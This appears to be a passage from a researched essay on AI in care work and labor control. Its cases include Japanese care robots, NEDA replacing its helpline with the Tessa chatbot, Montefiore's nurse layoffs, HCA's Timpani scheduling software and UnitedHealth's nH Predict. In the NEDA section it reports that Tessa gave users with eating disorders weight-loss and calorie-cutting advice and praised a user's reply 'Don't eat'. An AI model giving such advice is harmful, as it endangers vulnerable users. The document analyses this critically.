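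Other studies find less harm. Huang and Bowblis compared 17 measures of quality for long-stay residents at 691 for-profit homes in Ohio between 2005 and 2010, and found no decline under private equity. They also used distance to correct for differences between patients, but their correction made the private equity homes look better rather than worse. Both studies could be right, since Huang and Bowblis looked at long-stay residents and didn't study deaths.

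Gandhi and colleagues find that private equity owners spent about $2 more per patient per day on staff where nursing homes faced a lot of competition. Where there was little competition, they paid for extra registered nurses entirely by cutting other nursing staff. This fits Hart and colleagues' view that competition restrains cost cutting, and suggests that some families do notice quality when they have several homes to choose from.

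An owner that used AI to cut staff would receive the same daily payment, serve the same vulnerable patients, and have little reason to fear that they would leave. But unlike a private equity purchase, AI might do some of the missing staff's work. Suppose nursing assistants work 100 hours, including 20 on paperwork, and software halves the paperwork. If the home cuts their hours to 97, patients get 87 hours of attention instead of 80. If it cuts them to 85, patients get only 75. Staffing hours fall in both cases, so they alone don't reveal whether patients get more attention or less.

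AI also doesn't bring debt or rent, and its logs could make some failures easier to find if someone independent can examine them. The nursing home studies show what can happen when owners keep the savings, whatever the owners think of their workers, so they are not evidence of a motive to control labor.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan provides the best evidence that technology in care need not mean fewer staff. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26 percent of which used robots. The most common robots were monitoring systems that alert staff when a resident falls or gets out of bed. Others helped staff lift residents, helped residents walk or bathe, or kept them company.

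Japanese nursing homes with robots had 3 to 8 percent more staff than similar homes without them. That doesn't show that the robots were the reason, so the researchers used differences in government subsidies to test whether they were. Each prefecture, or regional government, decided how many robots it would help nursing homes buy. Homes in prefectures with generous subsidies were more likely to have robots, although labor markets looked similar in prefectures with and without subsidies.

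By this method, robots led to 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses. Managers were also less likely to report problems keeping staff. The researchers suggest that the simple comparison understated the effect because homes that struggled to hire were more likely to turn to robots.

The 28 percent increase in care workers is hard to take literally. The average home had 42 care workers, so it would mean about 12 more people. Yet robots had no significant effect on revenue growth, the government sets prices, and the homes were already nearly full. Many of the new workers were probably part-time. All the growth was among "non-regular" staff, who have flexible contracts and fewer benefits. Because the survey didn't record hours, a home that replaced one full-time worker with two half-time workers would appear to have grown.

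Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) says the method let the researchers "confidently isolate" the effect of robots. The paper itself makes a more cautious claim, that robots "may not be detrimental" to workers or quality.

An earlier version of the study, by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, found that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses. The researchers thought this reflected a lighter workload, but it could also mean that the homes could keep staff while paying less. We can't tell which is right from monthly pay without data on hours.

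Even so, a control motive seems unlikely here. These homes are nonprofits by law, and care work in Japan had about twice as many job offers per applicant as the average job. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902, so the homes had few worker rents to take. Their main problem was finding and keeping enough workers.

A later study followed homes between 2020 and 2022 and also found better retention, but a much weaker link with staffing. The researchers report in a summary for the Cato Institute that doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3 percent more caregivers. Homes with more robots used restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston report in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that staff moved toward "human touch" tasks as robots took over other work. But robots that help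 residents move around were associated with more falls.

In AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, an interview published by an association for anthropology and aging, the anthropologist James Wright describes spending seven months at a Japanese care home before, during and after its trials of a robot that lifted residents, a robotic seal, and a humanoid called Pepper. He calls the attempts to introduce them failures. In a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, he writes that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move them, clean them, explain them to residents again and again, watch them while they were running, and put them away.

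Wright's study of one home can't show what usually happens, and its three robots didn't include the bed and fall monitors most strongly linked with staffing in the larger studies. A sensor under a mattress needs much less attention than a humanoid robot. But Wright could watch how people spent their time, while the surveys relied largely on managers' answers. In a separate 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, over 85 percent agreed that lifting robots reduced the physical burden on workers, but the workers could have answered that question better.

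The homes in the surveys could have more staff partly because of the extra work that Wright observed, since they may have to hire people to look after the robots. Better retention is evidence against this explanation, because extra chores would give workers little reason to stay. Records of how staff spent their hours before and after the robots arrived would help settle the question.

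## AI in place of care staff after a union drive or a strike

The Japanese nursing homes turned to robots when they couldn't find enough workers. By contrast, the National Eating Disorders Association in 2023 and Montefiore Medical Center, a hospital in the Bronx, in 2026 adopted software around the time their workers were demanding more from them. Workers at both American organizations accused management of replacing them with software, and management denied it.

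### The eating disorders helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a nonprofit, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people contacted it by phone, text or online chat in its last full year. A few paid staff supervised a large group of volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders.

In 2023 NEDA closed its helpline and planned to move to a chatbot called Tessa. Most of the dates come from WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, a republished NPR report, and from Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization*. Abbie Harper, who worked on the helpline, gives the staff's account in *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023).

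| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Tessa goes into operation |
| September 2022 | Helpline staff petition managers for safer working conditions |
| March 17, 2023 | The staff win a union election |
| March 27 | The election result becomes official |
| March 31 | NEDA tells the staff it will lay them off in June and move to Tessa |
| May 29–30 | NEDA learns that Tessa may have given harmful advice, and takes it offline |
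| June 1 | The helpline closes |

According to news reports, NEDA acted four days after the staff unionized, but that interval starts on March 27. The union vote was two weeks before the layoffs. Reports differ on how many people lost their jobs. Four full-time workers formed the union, WHYY reported that five people received notice, and other reports put the paid staff at six. NEDA said five or six, plus two supervisors. Turnover was high, so the number may have changed from month to month. NEDA counted between 90 and 165 volunteers at a time, while Harper said there were up to 200. WHYY dates the closure to May, while the staff date it to June 1, but NEDA was winding the service down during those weeks.

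NEDA said the union had nothing to do with its decision. Contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and more of them involved suicide, self-harm or child abuse. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46 percent of first contacts, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days. Managers also told volunteers in an email that NEDA now had a legal duty to report certain dangers to the authorities, and that this had raised its insurance premiums. Lauren Smolar, a vice president, said the volunteers were not professionals and had no crisis training.

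Harper called the decision "union busting, plain and simple". Harper said the staff had asked for more colleagues, better training and chances of promotion, but not more money. They held an election because NEDA would not recognize their union voluntarily. They also say managers retaliated against the people who signed the September petition.

NEDA's difficulties were real. Seventy thousand people a year is about 190 a day, far too many for six employees, so the helpline depended on volunteers. The staff's complaints about overwork support this part of NEDA's account.

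However, these difficulties don't fully explain NEDA's response. Liability was a reason to stop asking volunteers to handle emergencies, but NEDA could have kept its paid staff to make referrals, or trained them for crises. Long waits were a reason to add capacity. Smolar said it was unacceptable for people to wait a week to learn about specialized treatment, but Tessa was not designed to find treatment for them. One volunteer suggested keeping the human helpline and using a chatbot to screen people first, at any hour.

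### What researchers had tested Tessa for

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led the team that built Tessa with 2018 funding from NEDA. Only about 20 percent of people with eating disorders get formal help, and the team wanted to reach some of the others. Tessa took users through a several-week course on body image, with exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. Its replies came from a script. Fitzsimmons-Craft told NPR that Tessa did not offer open-ended listening, which the helpline perhaps had.

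In 2022, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues published a randomized trial of the program. They gave some women at high risk of an eating disorder access to Tessa and put the rest on a waiting list. After three and six months, concern about weight and body shape had fallen more among the women who used Tessa, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The benefit is small but could be worthwhile for a program that costs little to offer to each additional person.

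The trial provides very little evidence about whether Tessa could replace a helpline. The researchers excluded women who already had an eating disorder, while many people who contacted the helpline had one and some were suicidal. Helpline users also chose what to talk about. To find out whether Tessa was an adequate substitute, NEDA would have had to compare it with the volunteers on the kinds of questions people brought to them.

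NEDA also told Vice that 700 women had tested Tessa and that 375 of them, a little more than half, had rated it 100 percent helpful. These ratings are a poor check on safety, because a person with an eating disorder may welcome advice on losing weight.

Fitzsimmons-Craft's team had already found that the scripted program could respond badly. Tessa asked one user to choose a small, healthy eating goal, and when the user answered "Don't eat", it congratulated them on their hard work. When it asked users to recall feeling good about their bodies, one described being underweight enough to see their bones, and the scripted reply was also encouraging. The researchers fixed some of these problems, but the program still missed warning signs.

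The harmful advice in May 2023 came from a question-and-answer feature that Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added in 2022. The feature used generative AI, which let Tessa write replies that were not in its script. Cass's chief executive told NPR that the feature was part of a systems upgrade and that NEDA's contract allowed it. NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had never told the organization about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

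People who should have known about the feature evidently did not. In late May a NEDA spokesperson told Vice that Tessa followed "predetermined pathways", and Fitzsimmons-Craft told NPR that it could not go off the rails. Even Harper, writing after Tessa was withdrawn, thought it had used stock language. The trial was therefore weak evidence that Tessa could serve the helpline's purpose, and it did not test the new feature.

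The public learned of the problem from Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder. She said Tessa had recommended counting calories and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer a day. According to Maxwell, NEDA first called her claims a lie in a social media post, then deleted the post after receiving screenshots (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar advice from Tessa. Vice's reporter, however, typed "I hate my body" and got no reply, and a helpline volunteer received links unrelated to the questions.

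Maxwell and Conason both recognized the advice as dangerous. Their screenshots show harmful output, but none of the accounts identifies a user who followed the advice and became ill.

### NEDA's motive

The staff's best evidence is the timing, since NEDA announced the closure four days after the election result became official. Few organizations could plan the end of a 20-year-old service in four days, so NEDA had probably decided earlier. If the decision came before the September petition, the union could not have been the reason, but the staff's case is stronger if NEDA decided while they were organizing. Harper says that NEDA described the change as long anticipated, but NEDA has not published a dated record that would confirm this.

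NEDA had been paying for the Tessa project since 2018, so it did not commission Tessa to defeat the union. That doesn't settle why NEDA closed the helpline, a separate decision it made after running Tessa and the helpline side by side for more than a year.

The surge in demand could also have led to both the union and the layoffs. It exhausted the staff, who organized to get help, and gave managers reasons to stop running a helpline. The two events could then have happened close together even if no manager minded the union.

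The available documents don't show hostility to the union. NPR obtained a recording of the March 31 call and the email managers sent to volunteers that day, and the passages it quoted are about legal duties, insurance and the new technology. But these were prepared explanations for people who were losing their roles, and an employer that wanted to avoid a union would be very unlikely to say so there. Internal messages from the previous winter would be much better evidence.

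NEDA's explanations changed. On the call, the board chair, Geoff Craddock, described "a transition to Tessa". In May a spokesperson said Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline but a completely different program. Such a change can point to a hidden motive, but NEDA may just have been playing down Tessa's role because the plan was attracting criticism.

NEDA closed the whole helpline rather than singling out union supporters. This also ended the volunteers' work as helpers, and NEDA asked them to test the chatbot instead. The full closure fits NEDA's account that the service had become too risky. It is also what an employer would do if it wanted no union on the helpline, since everybody the union represented would leave.

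NEDA stopped using Tessa once it had evidence of harm, but it still closed the helpline on June 1. This suggests that the closure didn't depend much on Tessa working well. Reversing the decision would have been difficult with only two days left, but an organization that mainly cared about the quality of the replacement would have run both services for a while after March and compared them.

A transfer gain was probably unimportant. The staff had not asked for higher pay, and a handful of charity workers probably had few worker rents to lose. If NEDA had a control motive, it was to limit the staff's ability to organize and demand changes in how the helpline ran. NEDA plausibly had enough reason to close the helpline even without a union, but it has not shown that it would have closed it when and how it did.

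### The nurses' strike and the AI clauses

Montefiore's dispute began with a larger conflict in which about 15,000 nurses went on strike on January 12, 2026, at three New York City hospital systems: Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the main issues were staffing, health benefits and protection from violence, and that the nurses' union, the New York State Nurses Association, also wanted limits on AI. Montefiore's spokesman, Joe Solmonese, called the union's demands reckless and said they would cost $3.6 billion.

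Montefiore's nurses ratified their contract on February 11, after about a month on strike. The union's announcement, NYSNA's *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026), lists raises of about 4 percent in each of three years and the first safeguards on AI in these contracts. Many reports say Montefiore's nurses were on strike for 41 days, but that was the length of the strike at NewYork-Presbyterian, whose nurses accepted a contract on February 21, according to WABC's *Last of NYC's striking nurses to head back to work* (2026).

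Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) quotes two of the safeguards at Montefiore. If AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, the hospital must meet with the union to avoid those effects. The hospital also cannot require nurses to use AI that overrides their reasonable clinical decisions.

Neither provision bans layoffs. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site hostile to the union's leadership, criticized a similar clause at NewYork-Presbyterian for the same reason. That clause requires the hospital only to discuss such effects in good faith. The criticism seems fair, because an employer could hold the discussion and still eliminate the jobs.

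### Twelve utilization review nurses

When the nurses returned to Montefiore in February, 12 of them found that their work had changed. They did utilization review, which means showing a patient's insurer that care is medically necessary and should be covered. For example, if a doctor wants to keep a patient in the hospital for another two nights, a nurse reads the chart, picks out the test results that justify the stay, and sends them to the insurer. If the insurer refuses to pay, the nurse can argue the case.

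Insurers refuse treatment requests often enough for this to matter. Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026) reports that insurers turned down at least one in eight requests for advance approval in three large parts of the American insurance system. Marilyn Shuler had worked at Montefiore for 39 years and in utilization review for six. She told the Bronx Times, in *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, that most cases were complex and "don't fit a template".

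According to Prism (2026), the nurses had to start using Datavant software, which shortens the process of sending patients' information to insurers. They assumed it would help clear the backlog left by the strike. When the number of cases returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it. A union representative warned them on May 6 that the hospital planned to eliminate their jobs, and on May 28 the hospital sent each of them a letter giving 45 days' notice. Their positions ended on July 12.

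Montefiore denies that it replaced the nurses with Datavant's software. Solmonese called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading", and a spokesperson described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. The hospital has not said publicly who does the nurses' work now. Ajita Mathew, another Montefiore nurse, told the Bronx Times that management had said someone would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart to send them to the insurer. Mathew was unsure whether this would be a nurse or a machine.

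Datavant's advertising leaves both possibilities open. Datavant (2024) announced a product that automates hospitals' responses to insurers' requests for medical records. According to InsuranceNewsNet's copy of the announcement, hospital staff can still handle exceptions. Datavant calls another product an "AI-powered platform" on its page *Clinical Insights Platform*. Neither the announcement nor the page shows which product Montefiore uses.

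The difference matters because utilization review involves more than sending records. If the software only sends them, someone else must decide which records support the case and what to do when the insurer refuses. Datavant's employees or Montefiore's managers may now do this, or perhaps nobody does it as carefully as before.

### Two grievances without a ruling

The union says the layoffs broke the new contract. It filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, arguing that Montefiore gave notice without first meeting to discuss how to avoid the effects on staffing. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) dates the first news report of this grievance to July 17. The nurses have since filed a second one because they suspect that managers are doing work Datavant was supposed to take over, which the contract reserves for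 union members. As of December 8, 2026, no ruling on either grievance had been reported.

Montefiore's executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. Management had earlier told Mathew that it was not AI at all, but managers could hardly have been sure of that without knowing what the technology was. The executives may really not know, but a hospital that doesn't know how its contractor does the work would have had difficulty testing the technology.

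There is also no public evidence about the effect on patients. Neither side has published patient outcomes or figures on how often insurers refused to pay before and after the change. In *THE BRONX NEEDS REAL NURSES, NOT AI!* (2026), NYSNA warns of missed diagnoses and of surgeries that insurers never approve, but these are predictions.

In that press release, Shuler asked Montefiore to stop the layoffs, keep a licensed nurse on the final review, and use AI to support nurses.

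Montefiore does have a financial reason to care about the quality of this work, because an insurer may refuse to pay if the hospital sends it a weak case. A nursing home whose staff become less patient does not run the same risk. Montefiore can also count the refusals. Patients could still lose out, though, if the hospital saved more on staff than it lost in payments.

### Montefiore's motive

Montefiore gave notice 15 weeks after the nurses ratified their contract, so the timing is less notable than at NEDA. The timing of the software is more interesting, because the nurses found it in use when they returned from the strike. Hospitals seldom choose and install a system in a few days, so Montefiore probably arranged it before or during the strike.

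Montefiore might have wanted the software only to keep billing going while the nurses were out. That would be a practical response to a staff shortage, but it would also make a future strike less costly to the hospital, much as robots protect a factory owner from hold-up in Presidente's account. Montefiore hasn't said when it signed the contract with Datavant. If it signed before bargaining began in September 2025, the strike can't have been the cause.

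The raises could also have led to the layoffs even if the hospital had no wish to punish strikers. If software cost 6 percent more than the nurses it would replace, the hospital would have no financial reason to buy it at the old wages. After two 4 percent raises, the nurses would cost about 2 percent more than the software. Replacing them would then meet the broad definition of a control motive if their higher wages included a rent.

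No internal documents have become public. Shaiju Kalathil, a nurse and union leader, said the motive was "probably to cut corners", a guess about saving money rather than an accusation of retaliation. Solmonese said Montefiore invests in technology to get the best care and outcomes, which is too general to explain why the hospital eliminated these particular jobs.

The choice of jobs doesn't point to retaliation either. The contract covered thousands of Montefiore's nurses, and the hospital cut one small department whose work was largely reading and sending records. An employer looking for work to automate would naturally start there. None of the reports describes the 12 as leaders of the strike.

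The contract also limits what Montefiore can gain by displacing the nurses. They can use their seniority to claim other jobs in the hospital, though some have chosen to retire. A nurse who moves to another union job may lose little pay, and the union loses few members. The hospital saves money only if it would otherwise have hired somebody for the job the nurse takes.

The nurses' suspicion that managers are doing the work is potentially the best evidence of a control motive. If they are, Montefiore has moved some of the work to people outside the union without automating it. There could be an innocent explanation, such as managers filling in while Datavant learned the hospital's procedures, though this would become less convincing the longer the arrangement lasted.

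The timing therefore supports a control motive in both cases, and more strongly at NEDA, but it does not prove one. NEDA's staff lost their jobs, and NEDA conceded that its chatbot's advice may have been harmful. At Montefiore, nobody outside the hospital and its contractor yet knows what the software does or how well it works.

Tessa's failure became public because a user could read the advice, recognize the danger and save a screenshot. A mistake in utilization review would be much harder to spot, because the patient would receive what looked like an ordinary refusal from an insurer and might never learn that the hospital had left something out of the record.

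## AI that schedules, watches and directs care workers

Montefiore's 12 nurses lost their positions. Many other care workers keep theirs while software takes over decisions that they or their managers used to make, such as who works on Sunday or how long a patient needs nursing care. These decisions may improve, but workers may also have less freedom to refuse a shift or use their own judgment.

### Location checks in home care

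American law requires one such system, electronic visit verification (EVV), for aides paid by Medicaid to help disabled and older people at home with tasks like bathing and dressing. In 2016 Congress told the states to adopt it by January 2020 for personal care and January 2023 for home health care. States that don't comply lose some federal money. Each record must show who provided the service, who received it, what it was, where it took place, and when it began and ended.

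The law requires a location but not satellite tracking, though many states' apps use it. OnLabor's *Electronic visit verification surveils homecare workers and clients* describes apps that draw a boundary around the client's home and require the worker to be inside it when clocking in or out. Some states flag every other location as a violation, while others accept places that the client or worker entered in advance. In a 2020 survey, home care clients reported going out less because they feared breaking these rules. The tracking therefore restricts clients as well as workers, even though help with leaving the house is one of the main reasons to have an aide.

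*Electronic Visit Verification*, by Mateescu, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, draws on interviews with advocates, activists, and 20 workers and clients across the country. Mateescu found that electronic visit verification weakened the support disabled and older people relied on and gave both them and their workers extra, unacknowledged work. Workers have to verify their work several times a day. In *Working against the Clock* (2024), Mateescu adds that some systems check workers' identity biometrically and that the records show clients' habits in detail. The tracking app used in Arkansas was also glitchy, according to the writer Virginia Eubanks in Marketplace's *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects*.

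When the app records a visit incorrectly, the worker usually can't correct it without approval from the agency or the state program. If nobody approves the correction, the worker may go unpaid for hours they worked, and whoever would have paid for those hours saves the money. An aide earning $15 an hour who loses pay for one two-hour visit a month loses $360 a year.

States adopted EVV to prevent fraud, which also harms clients when an agency bills for visits that never happened. But the app can confirm only that a worker was at the right address at a given time, not that the client received care such as a bath. Twenty interviews can't show how common the problems are or whether fraud fell. Because Congress imposed EVV, its adoption is poor evidence of what home care employers wanted.

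### AI Now's study of nurses

Hospitals chose their own systems. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) lists the AI tools that American nurses encounter in a typical day and examines three closely: Timpani, which makes schedules; Oxevision, which watches patients; and the charting software of Epic, which sells electronic health records. The publisher, the AI Now Institute, is a research group critical of large AI companies.

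Wells and Park built the list from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, then refined it at a workshop. They left out older scoring tools that add up points by fixed rules. Gelonghui's *Study: Some Union Nurses Say Hospital AI Tools May Be Making Things Worse* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that 16 registered nurses in six states took part in eight focus groups and about 60 nurses came to the workshop. All belonged to National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States.

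The sixteen participants were split into eight groups, an average of two per group, so the sessions were closer to joint interviews than to ordinary focus groups. That may have produced more detail, but the authors acknowledge that the sample can't show how common the nurses' experiences are or how hospitals differ. The union's members know the work well, but they also had reason to emphasize what goes wrong because the union was campaigning against some of these tools.

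Wells and Park also dispute that there is a shortage of nurses, and blame understaffing on cost cutting. This matters for judging a hospital's motive, because a hospital that can't find nurses has an ordinary reason to schedule the ones it has more carefully. Wells and Park cite, among other facts, that health care leads American job growth, but that doesn't settle the question, since demand for nurses could be growing even faster.

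### Timpani and the right to refuse a shift

HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital chain, developed the scheduling software Timpani with the software company Palantir and introduced it in 2023. *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how Timpani combined forecasts of patient numbers with a profile of each nurse's possible roles and preferences to generate a schedule, which a manager then reviewed. Scheduling took managers one hour a month, down from 10 to 20.

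HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) says that Timpani runs millions of scenarios to find a good mix of experience on each shift, and that it met 98 percent of nurses' requests for days off. A nursing director says the time saved lets her talk to staff and help with patients.

Nurses interviewed by Wired gave a very different account, which Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarizes. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader in Florida, requested 50 particular shifts over four months and got different ones more than half the time. Nurses also said Timpani often scheduled too few people, or too few experienced ones. Retzloff recalled shifts with four junior colleagues, when the sickest patients had to wait for care while Retzloff guided the others. The nurses in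 Wells and Park's study complained of six shifts in a row, ignored leave requests and one badly understaffed shift in intensive care.

Some of these accounts are compatible with HCA's figures, because a system can grant nearly all the days off a nurse requests without accounting for which shifts the nurse wants to work. Others are harder to reconcile. HCA now says that Timpani schedules nurses on 1 percent of the days they ask to have off. At that rate, a nurse who requested 30 days off a year would have about a one-in-four chance of being scheduled on at least one of them. But Lee Barker, a nurse and union leader at an HCA psychiatric center in Missouri, said that essentially every nurse there had worked on a requested day off within a year. Either that center is far worse than the average for the roughly 130 hospitals that use Timpani, or Barker is exaggerating.

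HCA and the nurses also disagree about who can override the schedule. HCA says that nursing leaders make the final decisions. The nurses say that some local managers could edit schedules at first, but now have to send problem shifts to a team at headquarters in Nashville, which doesn't discuss them with the nurse. Both accounts could be true if the leaders who decide are in Nashville. But a distant team may not know what a manager on the ward knows, such as that a nurse has a long-planned medical appointment or that the only other person working on Sunday started last month.

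The time savings may also be smaller than HCA's figures suggest. Suppose a manager with 40 nurses saves 14 hours a month. If each nurse spends an extra 20 minutes a month trying to swap shifts, the nurses together lose more than 13 hours, which HCA's accounts wouldn't include. Retzloff and Barker say that when headquarters rejects an appeal, attempts to swap succeed only about half the time.

Michael Schlosser, an HCA executive, wrote in July 2026 that Timpani had improved retention and reduced the use of expensive contract nurses. Better forecasts or a transfer gain could explain the second result. A hospital that can't fill a Sunday shift has to offer its own staff a bonus or hire someone from outside. If the software assigns the shift to a nurse who can no longer refuse it, the hospital saves that money. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know how often nurses worked shifts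 they didn't want and what HCA had paid for such shifts before.

Such records may be hard to get. National Nurses United says HCA has refused its requests for information. In July 2026 a former HCA data science manager, Angelique Russell, sued the company, alleging that it routinely deleted the data behind the schedules, preventing audits, and fired Russell for raising concerns. HCA had not responded in court by early October. These are one side's allegations, but they concern records that HCA could produce.

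HCA denies that it designed Timpani to reduce staffing at patients' expense, and objected that the views of 16 union members don't show how well the software works. That is fair, but the time managers save doesn't show whether patients get good care. Barker said workplace injuries rose in Timpani's first year and that colleagues quit over it, while Schlosser reported better retention. Neither side has published a comparison of patients' outcomes before and after Timpani was introduced. The nurses planned to protest in Tampa on December 2, 2026, to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026).

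### Oxevision and the view through the door

Staff on psychiatric wards check on patients throughout the night, sometimes every few minutes, to make sure they are breathing and haven't hurt themselves. The British company Oxehealth developed Oxevision to help with these checks. A camera in the bedroom estimates the patient's pulse and breathing rate, and the software alerts staff to events such as a patient getting out of bed or staying in the bathroom for a long time. British hospitals have used it for years.

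The company argues that staff can check on patients without waking them and respond sooner to danger. It points to studies from hospitals where self-harm or falls declined after installation. In 2024 Jessica Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of surveillance technology in mental health wards, including cameras of this kind. They found too little evidence that the technology improved safety or reduced costs. They rated half of the studies as low quality, and nine had declared conflicts of interest.

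An alert directs staff to a location, but they can dismiss it, and on a ward with many false alarms they learn to do so. Patients have less choice. A camera in the bedroom can distress anyone, especially someone whose illness includes the belief that people are watching them, though some patients find it reassuring.

Whether the camera helps also depends on staffing. A nurse who opens the door may find a patient awake and crying, and sit down to talk, when the camera would record a normal pulse. If a ward keeps the same number of people at night, the camera gives them more information and may free them for such conversations. If the ward cuts the night shift because it has the camera, patients lose the part of the check that the camera can't do.

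### Epic and the nurse's notes

Nurses spend much of a shift typing, and most would be glad to do less of it. Epic's charting tool listens at the bedside and drafts the record. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that physicians at Mount Sinai Medical Center in Florida who used the tool spent nearly 30 percent less time on charting per visit, and that the hospital then extended it to nurses on its wards. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that another Epic tool cut the time nurses at Mercy Health spent on end-of-shift notes by 83 percent. Those notes are only part of a nurse's paperwork, so the total saving was presumably much smaller.

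In principle the nurse keeps control, because the tool only produces a draft. Fierce Healthcare's *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, an opinion piece from the employer's side, reports that at Advocate Health, a hospital system, the nurse who gave the care reviews and edits every draft, and more than 80 percent of nurses report meaningful time savings. But reviewing is also work, and Wells and Park open with a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends much of the night looking for errors in AI summaries. They also report that nurses often get no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake.

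Charting software becomes a means of labor control when hospitals use the chart to decide how many nurses a ward needs. In its magazine, National Nurses United (2024) quotes a nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Oakland who says that Epic's staffing figures leave out work that takes time, and are "more a snapshot of what we've done" than a measure of what the ward needs. If a nurse spends half an hour calming a frightened patient and doesn't record it, the software will leave that half hour out when it calculates staffing for the next shift. A tool that listens to everything might capture more of this work, but it could also give managers a minute-by-minute record of the nurse's work.

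### nH Predict and the insurer's case managers

The most detailed evidence that managers held workers to a computer's forecast concerns the insurer UnitedHealth. It sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance for older people. The government pays UnitedHealth a set monthly amount per member, so every extra day a member spends in a nursing home costs the company money. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need to stay. The algorithm compared the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients.

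In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, whose plan came from another insurer that used naviHealth. The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and the insurer followed that estimate and stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes showed that Walter was in severe pain and couldn't dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge ordered the insurer to pay for the additional weeks.

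Ross and Herman later obtained internal documents from naviHealth. Managers had told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the algorithm's forecast, and in 2023 they narrowed the margin to 1 percent. On a forecast of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to the average across a case manager's patients, an extra week for one patient would require shorter stays for others. Former employees said people who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

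UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, which it said follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. It called the tool a guide that helps families and nursing homes plan for a patient's needs. Doctors had to sign off on denials, so the software had no formal power to end anyone's coverage. But a target of 1 percent is hard to explain if the forecast was only a guide. Two people with the same broken hip can recover at very different speeds, so an employer that wanted case managers to use their judgment would expect them to depart from an average fairly often.

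The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, because patients who appeal a denial win about nine times in ten. That win rate doesn't establish the error rate for all denials, because by the families' own account patients appeal only about 0.2 percent of them, and those who appeal probably have the strongest cases. The low rate of appeals does show that hardly anybody was checking the rest.

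In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract, in which they say it promised that doctors and other clinical staff would decide on coverage. He did not decide whether UnitedHealth broke that promise.

A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Most of that rise may be unrelated to nH Predict, because these denials were refusals to start paying for care rather than decisions to stop.

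If the employees' account is right, UnitedHealth's close control of its case managers saved money by reducing the days of care patients got, not by lowering the managers' pay. A search for lost wages would therefore miss this use of labor control.

### Evidence that the tools help

Researchers have tested AI note-taking much more carefully than the other tools. Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two programs that draft notes from recorded appointments, or to neither. Doctors using one program spent 9.5 percent less time on each note than doctors using neither. The other program made no clear difference to the time spent. Burnout scores improved modestly with both. Doctors reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

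At the University of Wisconsin, Majid Afshar and colleagues gave 66 clinicians a similar program in random order over 24 weeks. The clinicians' burnout scores fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and they spent about half an hour less a day on documentation. A study at six health systems reported that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 52 to 39 percent in a month. It had no comparison group, so the two trials are better evidence.

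People in these trials knew whether they had the tool and reported their own burnout, so enthusiasm may account for some of the benefit. The trials also studied doctors and similar clinicians rather than ward nurses, who face more interruptions. Still, the results count in favor of AI in care work. The workers also had a good deal of freedom. The UCLA doctors used the programs in only about a third of their appointments, apparently because they could decide when it was worth it.

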